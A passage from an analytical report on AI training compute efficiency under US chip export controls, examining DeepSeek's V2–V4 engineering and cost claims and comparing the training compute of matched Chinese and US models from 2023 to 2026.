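| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, shared gain only | 3.4-fold | 22 months |
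| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, frontier models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | Least compute to match an earlier model | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Least compute to match an earlier model | 57-fold | 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A lab that is catching up can distil an existing model, copy published methods, and know in advance that its goal is achievable, while the first lab to get there had none of these advantages. The higher rates are therefore more relevant to a regulator setting a compute threshold who wants to know how soon smaller training runs will produce the same capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3- to 60-fold a year and concludes that thresholds must fall as training becomes more efficient.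 The lower rates are a better guide to what a lab could do with fixed compute if it had nobody to follow.

The result of a study of export controls can depend on the choice of baseline. A Chinese lab that becomes ten times as efficient in a year has done far better than we would expect from Ho and colleagues, but worse than Scher's median for an ordinary follower.

### What a change of rule could do to these estimates

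The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly avoids the error in the toy model of the Lucas critique, in which the forecaster mistook the efficiency of large labs for an effect of compute. The developer effects remove any advantage that a major developer has throughout the period, but the regression assumes that each developer's efficiency relative to the others never changes. If export controls made Alibaba more efficient from 2024 onwards, the regression would average its earlier and later efficiency and treat the difference as unexplained variation between models, so the results would not reveal the response that Lucas warned about.

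One robustness check lets β differ between periods. β is 0.64 in the first period and higher by 0.13 and 0.16 in the next two, and neither difference is statistically significant. The second period happens to begin in October 2023, the month the United States tightened its chip rules. But the check pools all developers, so it could miss a change at the Chinese labs. It is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the last difference runs from about −0.22 to 0.54, so β could have fallen by a third or nearly doubled relative to the first period.

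The sample also ends too early and leaves out reasoning models, which matter most. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because they had no data on inference compute. They report that including the ten they had left out makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, the best model in the regression, scores 138 on that index. DeepSeek, a lab under export controls, had already passed that score a month earlier with its reasoning model R1, which scores 140. By June 2026, the frontier had reached 162.

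A regression could test for a response to the controls directly by adding two terms:

γ × China × after + κ × China × after × (log10(compute) − 24)

Here "China" is 1 for models from Chinese developers and 0 for others, and "after" is 1 for models released after the rule took effect and 0 for earlier ones. The developer and period effects account for lasting differences between labs and for progress shared by all labs. γ therefore measures the change in Chinese labs' efficiency relative to other labs, for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If β is 0.79, a γ of 0.38 would mean Chinese labs became three times as efficient relative to the others. A negative γ would suggest that the controls had damaged their research. κ measures any change in how useful extra compute is to them.

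No published study appears to have estimated these terms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* and similar accounts describe how Chinese developers adapted to the controls, but they can't settle the question without this kind of comparison.

The test would be hard to run with the existing data. The sample begins in the same month as the original controls, so it has no earlier period for comparison, and only the later rule changes are usable. Smuggled or rented chips would not by themselves distort the result, because the regression uses training compute calculated from parameters and tokens, wherever the training took place. But this measure leaves out compute outside the training run, such as that used to generate synthetic data or to train a model that another lab then distils. If Chinese labs came to rely on this additional compute more than other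 labs did after a rule took effect, γ would be positive even if their own training methods had not improved.

There are also too few models, given how much efficiency varies within a single company (a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles). Suppose the 122 models from major developers split evenly between Chinese and other labs and between the periods before and after a rule, and that the unexplained differences follow a bell curve. The test would then miss a threefold change in relative efficiency nearly half the time, and would reliably detect only changes of more than about fourfold. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the models as independent, and only three of the ten major developers are Chinese.

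## The DeepSeek case, from V2 to V4

There are too few Chinese labs for a regression to show how export controls changed them, but one of them, DeepSeek, has described its methods in unusual detail. The Hangzhou lab relied on money from the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer until it took outside investment in May 2026. It released V2 in May 2024, V3 that December, the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and V4 in April 2026. Its record can show how export controls changed one lab, but not how common those changes are.

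### Four ways to save

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that most of its layers contain many small networks called experts. A router picks the eight highest-scoring experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. This design lets the model store more knowledge without a matching increase in computation per token.

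Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others, which leaves the chips that hold the less-used experts idle. The usual remedy is a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score and lowers the correction whenever that expert has received too many tokens. If experts A and B score 0.60 and 0.58 for the last place, a correction of −0.03 lowers A's score to 0.57, and the token goes to B.

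*Latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, saves memory when the model is in use. To write each new token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, so it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. Fetching this store (the KV cache) from memory can take longer than the calculations themselves. If h is a layer's input for one token, DeepSeek's models calculate

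c = W₁ × h, key = W₂ × c, value = W₃ × c

where the W's are matrices learned in training and c is much shorter than the keys and values. The model stores only c, with a small extra key for the token's position. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the company's own engineers, put V3's cache at 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

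DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed of calculation. With so few bits, one very large number in a group can cause small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this error by scaling each group of 128 activations (the numbers passing through the network) separately. They also found that the H800 chip adds 8-bit products too imprecisely. In one test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%, so they moved each running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

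The last saving came from communication between chips. V3's experts sit on 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens must travel between them. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's link to other chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules, according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation, so its engineers scheduled the chips to calculate on one batch of text while exchanging data for another. They also sent each token to at most four machines, and saved enough memory to avoid splitting single layers across chips, a common technique that needs very fast links. If the chips had communicated and calculated in turn, the training run would have needed roughly twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations.

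| Saving | What it reduces | Effect on capability per FLOP | Was it a response to the controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | Raises it | Probably not, since it needs more communication, which the H800 handles badly |
| Latent attention | Memory when the model is in use | Little or none | Probably not, since it helps any lab that serves long conversations |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory per operation | Little or none | Partly, since any lab would want it but chip-hours matter more to a lab that can't buy chips |
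| Communication code | Time that chips spend waiting | None | Very likely, though any lab that spreads experts over many machines would gain |

Only the mixture of experts clearly increases compute efficiency. The other techniques let DeepSeek get more operations out of each chip or serve more users with it, and they would barely show up in a plot of capability against training compute.

Even with clever code, V3's speed still depended on good hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated that communication over a standard network between machines would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second per user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

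### V3's training compute and its $5.6 million

V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same amount of text, eleven times as much. Zhao and colleagues give a similar ratio, with 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat all other open models on several tests of knowledge, so it appears to have done better than Llama with about a tenth of the compute. However, the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, given Meta's reputation for inefficient training.

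The well-known cost of $5.576 million comes from a short table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The chip-hours are consistent with the FLOP estimate. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 by the pre-training chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit calculations, which is the same as the H100's, and about 17% of its peak for 8-bit calculations. The 16-bit figure is good but believable. This check would not reveal whether a lab had understated both its tokens and its chip-hours, because outsiders can verify the size of a published model but not how much text it was trained on.

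DeepSeek said the total left out its earlier research and experiments. If it divided its spending as MiniMax and Z.ai did, the R&D compute behind V3 cost about $25–45 million. The table also appears to omit the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3, since 5,000 chip-hours would hardly cover it. The total also assumes that each chip rents for $2 per hour. Buying the 2,048 chips in the training cluster would have cost $41 million at about $20,000 each, the price implied by one estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock.

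The original figure is still a fair estimate of what one training run cost, but people keep comparing it with the budgets of whole companies. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) called $6 million "pocket change" compared with what OpenAI and Google spend.

### Scarcity or the existing trend

The case for scarcity is that DeepSeek learned to work around slow links, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, often spoke of limited resources. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He explained that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources.

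Two years later, a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors began to circulate in China. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, published translated excerpts, though Liang has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. In it he says that Chinese labs are better than American ones at controlling costs because the Americans "don't have to do it". This reasoning matches the theory of induced innovation, and Brookings made much the same argument in January 2025.

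But the 2024 interview also contains evidence against the idea that chip controls made Chinese labs more efficient. Liang estimated that, 21 months after the first controls, the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. His account of how latent attention began also doesn't depend on a chip shortage. He said a young researcher reviewed how attention methods had developed and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months making work.

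The main rival explanation is that V3 continued an existing decline in training costs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Amodei runs Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to defend the controls.

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. After about a year of normal progress, a model as good as Sonnet should cost three or four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than the best US models, by the equivalent of a twofold difference in training cost, so a model eight times cheaper than US models from a year earlier would be on trend.

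A factor of eight is too high by Amodei's own dates, because elsewhere in the essay he described V3 as close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older, which is less than a year of progress. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's final run was 5.4 times cheaper. The table shows how much cheaper the run should have been after 7 to 10 months, using Amodei's rate and three of the published rates of efficiency growth.

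| Yearly gain | Expected saving if V3 equals Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 is worse by Amodei's factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 to 2.4 times | 3.6 to 4.7 times |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.8 to 4.5 times | 5.7 to 8.9 times |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 5.0 to 10 times | 10 to 20 times |

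Amodei's conclusion holds at his fourfold rate only if V3 was worse than Sonnet by about as much as he thought. If the two models were equally good, V3 was well ahead of that trend. DeepSeek claimed that V3's performance was broadly comparable to Sonnet's but admitted that it was slightly behind on engineering tasks, while Amodei said Sonnet was much better at real-world coding. The comparison also uses dollar costs, which depend on hardware and chip prices as well as methods, and his fourfold rate was a guess. V3 was probably near the trend, but nobody can place it precisely.

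Scarcity could have made DeepSeek improve faster, even though DeepSeek was only near the trend. If it shared the fourfold disadvantage that Liang described in mid-2024, reaching the trend by December meant improving much faster than everyone else for a few months. Scarcity could explain that, but so could copying published methods.

Amodei also questioned whether DeepSeek was short of chips. He thought it had probably received its H800s before the October 2023 ban. He relied on reports, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, that it had 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H100. That total would be within a factor of two or three of what the major US labs had, and the V3 run would have used about 4% of the chips. He concluded that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations, and credited its engineers' talent.

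If he is right about the H800s, V3 tests the 2022 rules, not the stricter ones that followed. The 2022 rules let Chinese labs buy fast chips with slow links between them, and DeepSeek's clearest adaptation was to the slow links. We can't infer from V3 how a lab would respond to losing most of its compute.

R1 is weak evidence for either side. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a stage that Amodei thought had probably been very cheap. The method was so new that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, which briefly let several companies produce similar models. Amodei expected the biggest spenders to regain their advantage as everyone scaled up. A new training method may therefore weaken the link between compute and capability for a while, with or without export controls.

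### V4 and its successors

DeepSeek kept making its models larger while using a smaller share of them for each token.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

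DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. By the usual formula, V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and V4-Flash 2.5 × 10^24. V4-Pro came sixteen months after V3 and took about three times as much compute. If DeepSeek had matched the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, the increase would have been more than eightfold. These totals leave out reinforcement learning, which may account for a large share of the compute used to train a recent model.

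V4-Flash is the better evidence of rising efficiency. It took about three-quarters of V3's training compute, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model (the version before post-training) beat V3.2's, an improved V3, on most benchmarks. Other labs also became more efficient in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Flash, and the comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek improved faster.

The largest change in V4 is to attention, and it matters most for very long texts. Some layers merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one and use only the most relevant merged entries for each new token. In a text of a million tokens, such a layer in V4-Pro would have 250,000 merged entries and use 1,024 of them for each new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800, and use them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed so that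 the model doesn't lose nearby detail.

DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. For V4-Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller on short texts, and they reduce the compute needed to run the model far more than the compute needed to train it. They could still raise capability indirectly, because a model that needs less compute per token can reason for longer with the same total compute.

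DeepSeek also continued its work on slow links. It divides the experts into small groups, or waves, so that a chip can calculate on one wave while the data for the next arrive. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d, the width of the expert, is 3,072. The ratio is

6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip performing 600 trillion operations per second would therefore need links of only about 98 gigabytes per second to avoid waiting for data. DeepSeek advises chip makers that more bandwidth than this is of little use. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the model ran ordinary tasks 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with a strong conventional one. This looks like induced innovation, since the method saves bandwidth between chips, which US rules made scarce in 2022. It also suggests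 that limits on bandwidth hurt DeepSeek less than they once did.

Training at a larger scale brought new problems. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, but V4's loss jumped suddenly, and kept doing so even after the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint. They found two fixes but said they did not fully understand why the fixes worked. A lab learns about such problems and how to fix them only by training large models, which a chip shortage makes harder.

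*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier. The estimate is based on standard reasoning tests alone, on which V4-Pro, with its longest reasoning, did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the benchmark results were DeepSeek's own. V4-Pro was further behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge.

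A less flattering estimate appeared in July 2026, when Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on minutes of Liang's meeting with investors. According to the minutes, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed, the company believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and had obtained comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

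These two estimates of the lag lead to different conclusions about efficiency. If the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples, a lab with a twentieth of their compute and the same efficiency would be about 14 months behind. A lag of 12 to 18 months would therefore mean that DeepSeek was about as efficient as its rivals, while a lag of three to six months would mean it was six to eleven times as efficient. Both results are only rough, because the minutes don't make clear which compute the "twentieth" refers to.

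Liang's explanations of the lag don't quite agree either. In the minutes, he attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing resources. In the transcript, he says the gap in post-training comes mainly from a lack of high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast DeepSeek can close it. He was also speaking to investors, who were more likely to pay for chips if they believed chips were what DeepSeek lacked.

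*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) continues in the same direction. It describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a separate component called Engram. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. It also shares its cache between layers, which saves more memory. An outsider estimating its training compute must first work out which active parameter count applies during training, and the answer could change the estimate twofold.

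### What one lab can show

V3 disproved the claim that a lab without the best Nvidia chips was bound to fall years behind. But this one case is weak evidence of how much compute matters on average or how the export controls affected DeepSeek.

The hypothetical forecaster of 2022 would have been in a similar position when V3 came out, just before her deadline at the end of 2024. She had predicted a gap of 13 months if efficiency grew at the usual rate, and seven if scarcity pushed the lab to improve much faster. Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months is at or near the lower figure, but she couldn't be sure that scarcity was the reason. Her forecast assumed that the lab started level with the leaders and that its compute stayed flat, and she wouldn't know whether either was true of DeepSeek. If its compute had grown, the usual rate of progress could have produced the same gap.

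DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded, and a lab ruined by the controls would not have published a report like the one on V4. In 2024 DeepSeek was one of seven Chinese start-ups building large models, all under the same US rules. Most Chinese companies were then copying the design of Meta's Llama models. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was unusually willing to change the design, and it was also the only company outside the big technology firms with a reserve of 10,000 A100 chips. If scarcity alone produced innovation, the start-ups with fewer chips should have been at least as inventive.

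## Compute efficiency of Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2026

Comparing the training compute of Chinese and US models of about equal ability is a broader test than the DeepSeek case. If the Chinese models consistently took less, their developers were probably more efficient, whether or not scarcity was the cause. But few leading developers publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

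The most accurate way to estimate training compute is to count operations with the 6ND formula, which requires the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how busy the chips were. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so savings like those from DeepSeek's 8-bit training don't appear in its figures.

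If a developer describes its hardware instead, Epoch AI calculates the compute from the chip-time. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation, so the choice within that range changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, is less certain because its developers did not report the precision of their calculations, which could change the result fourfold.

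Developers of closed models rarely publish a model's size or the amount of text used to train it, but anyone can measure how fast a model writes. A chip has to read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, so smaller models usually run faster. Epoch AI used speed to judge that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly had several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Price is a weaker clue, because a company can charge less by accepting a lower profit. Neither speed nor price shows how much text the developer used for training. If the model's size and the amount of text are each uncertain by a factor of five, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 25.

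As a last resort, researchers can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark to models with known compute, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's score. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method cannot measure efficiency, because it assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. If a lab needs only 10^25 FLOP to reach a score that normally takes 4 × 10^25, the method gives an estimate of 4 × 10^25 and the lab looks average. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of compute and benchmarks.

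Epoch AI also rates its confidence in each estimate. Nine times out of ten, it expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of a *confident* estimate, 10 of a *likely* one and about 31 of a *speculative* one. If the errors in two estimates are independent, their ratio could be off by a factor of 4.7 when both are confident and 26 when both are likely. The ratings are not always consistent. The guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports, but Epoch AI rates it as likely in its published data.

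### Matched pairs

The table pairs US and Chinese models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using data Epoch AI had published by May 2026. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP. The ratio is the US model's compute divided by the Chinese model's, so a ratio above 1 means the Chinese model used less compute. The last column adjusts the ratio for the difference in release dates, assuming that efficiency triples every year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

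| US model | Compute | ECI | Chinese model | Compute | ECI | Ratio | Ratio corrected for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 21, likely | 126.0 | Qwen2-72B (Jun 2024) | 3.0, confident | 125.7 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Jul 2024) | 7.9, confident | 125.5 | Qwen2-72B (Jun 2024) | 3.0, confident | 125.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) | 38, confident | 129.1 | Qwen2.5-72B (Sep 2024) | 7.8, confident | 129.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
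| Llama 4 Maverick (Apr 2025) | 2.2, likely | 133.1 | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 3.3, confident | 133.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Grok 3 (Feb 2025) | 350, likely | 139.2 | Qwen3-235B (Apr 2025) | 4.8, likely | 139.7 | 73 | 59 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) | 4.9, confident | 140.8 | Kimi K2 (Jul 2025) | 3.0, confident | 140.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 33, likely | 142.0 | GLM-4.6 (Sep 2025) | 4.4, likely | 141.4 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
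| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 66, speculative | 150.0 | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 5.8, likely | 148.2 | 11 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | 500, speculative | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 5.8, likely | 148.2 | 86 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025) | no estimate | 146.7 | MiniMax-M2.5 (Feb 2026) | no estimate | 147.4 | unknown | unknown |

Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot makes Kimi, and Z.ai makes GLM. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, so its compute is better known than GPT-5's.

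Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B are the best pair to compare because both training compute estimates are rated confident and the models came out 58 days apart. Dividing each estimate by six times the model's parameter count implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. Alibaba therefore trained a model less than a fifth of the size on slightly more text. The raw ratio of Llama's compute to Qwen's is 38 / 7.8, or about 4.9.

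Some of that difference comes from the date, since a later model should need less compute. The dates are 58 days apart, or 0.16 of a year. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the later model should need about 1.19 times less compute (3^0.16), which lowers the ratio from 4.9 to 4.1. The ratio would be 3.7 with a sixfold yearly gain and 3.1 with MIRI's median of 16-fold. The choice of rate makes little difference because the dates are close.

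The test scores are a bigger problem, because Epoch AI's interval for Qwen2.5's ECI runs from 124.9 to 133.2. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4.8 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 70B and scored 3.5 points higher, so one point corresponds to about 1.6 times as much compute. If Qwen2.5's true score were 127, and extra compute helped it as much as it helped Llama, Alibaba would have needed about 2.5 times as much compute to match Llama, and its efficiency advantage would fall from a factor of 4.1 to 1.6.

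Revisions to the index can also change a model's score by more than a point. In an earlier edition with data to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Llama 3.1 405B at 127.8 instead of 129.1. It scored DeepSeek-V3 at 136.5 because it grouped the original model with an improved version from March 2025. In that edition, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick would not have counted as a match.

### How the choice of US model changes the result

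Chinese models took less compute in the same eight of the nine pairs with estimates, both before and after correcting for dates. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on the US company. Kimi K2.5 looks 47 times as efficient as Grok 4 but only 6.8 times as efficient as GPT-5. That gap is between xAI and OpenAI, which can both buy advanced chips freely. Without the two xAI pairs, the corrected ratios range from 0.9 to 6.8, with a median of 3.0. Three of the remaining seven pairs involve Meta, which also has a reputation for inefficient training.

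A different choice of US model can reverse the result. Microsoft released Phi-4 and xAI released an updated Grok-2 on the same day in December 2024. Phi-4 scored slightly higher, at 131.2 against 130.8, with about a thirtieth of the compute. It also scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about an eighth of the compute, or between a sixth and a seventh after correcting for the three months between their releases. Phi-4's compute figure excludes the compute behind the model-generated text that Microsoft used to train its Phi models. Llama 4 Maverick's figure has a similar omission if Meta trained it alongside a much larger model, as it did with some Llama 4 models. The table also understates the compute behind any Chinese model that learned from a stronger model.

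The date correction also matters more when the models' release dates are further apart. Qwen2-72B came out almost 15 months after GPT-4. If efficiency triples each year, Qwen2-72B was 1.8 times as efficient as expected for its date. If efficiency instead grows 16-fold a year, the rate MIRI found for labs catching up, it was only about a quarter as efficient as expected. The later pairs were released closer together, but their compute estimates are less reliable. Before the date correction, the estimated compute ratio between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is 11, but given Epoch AI's ratings of the two estimates, it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 700.

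Matching by ECI may also overstate the capability of Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests, however, can be biased against Chinese models because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform worse.

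The pairs suggest that leading Chinese labs got more out of their training runs than many US labs did, perhaps by a factor of about three. They can't show that export controls caused the difference, because every model in the table came out after the October 2022 controls, so there is no earlier baseline, and the ratios are too uncertain to show a trend since then.

More recent comparisons cannot be completed because no compute estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI lists ECI scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no training compute. Kimi K2.6 (151.6) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (152.6) would be a good match, but Epoch AI has no compute figure for either. It has a compute figure for DeepSeek's V4-Pro but no ECI score.

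### Final runs and R&D compute

Even accurate training figures could mislead readers about which lab is more efficient. Suppose two labs release equally good models. The first uses 10 × 10^24 FLOP for its final training run and the same amount on experiments. The second uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its final run and 20 × 10^24 on experiments. The second lab looks twice as efficient in a table of final-run compute, although it used 25% more compute overall.

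Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They took the two Chinese companies' R&D spending from their stock market listing documents, and estimated the cost of each released model's final run from its FLOP. A company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it, so they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

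| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax (Oct 2024 to Sep 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 15 to 1 on final runs but by 35 to 1 on R&D. Comparing only final runs therefore understates MiniMax's disadvantage by more than half. For Z.ai the two ratios are closer, at 18 to 1 and 23 to 1.

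The MiniMax result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from others, so it leaves out any research on its own machines.

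Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, because they can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The study covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it can't establish how much a follower saves. It does show that both Chinese labs, with far smaller budgets than OpenAI's, still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs.

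### Whether efficiency can close a tenfold gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asked in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if they help these labs more than they help the leaders. If every lab becomes three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute remains.

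Epoch AI expects richer labs to have an advantage in inventing better methods, although a lab with little compute could still outdo them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

The lab could also copy the leaders' methods. Within seven months, and with little public information, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The team's program scored about 80% on one accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much compute. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leaders can copy too, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced o1's approach in about two weeks. Copying also takes time, even for a lab that understands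 a new method at once. If the lab's next training run takes three months and the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples, the leaders' effective compute nearly doubles during that run.

Finally, the lab could train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI considers this the most helpful of the three. It guesses that a lab could come very close to broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Leading labs can limit this approach by keeping their best models private, and the smaller lab still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

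If using the outputs of stronger models reduced a tenfold compute gap by a factor of three to five, the lab would still be at a two- to threefold disadvantage. At the same twelvefold growth rate, it would be about three to six months behind the leaders instead of eleven. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It acknowledges that its evidence is limited, and it does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

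The best argument against this conclusion is that savings can multiply. Epoch AI mostly compares each approach separately with the whole tenfold gap, yet a 1.3-fold advantage from invention, 1.5-fold from copying and fivefold from stronger models would together come to almost ten. But such gains often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several improvements to language models. And if the richer labs are also better at inventing, as Epoch AI suspects, the invention factor is below 1.

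Some labs also seem to have overcome a tenfold difference in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute, but it did so almost six months later, when OpenAI already had GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154. Kimi K2.5 is good evidence that a lab can catch up with an older model on a tenth of the training compute, but not that it can keep up with the newest ones.

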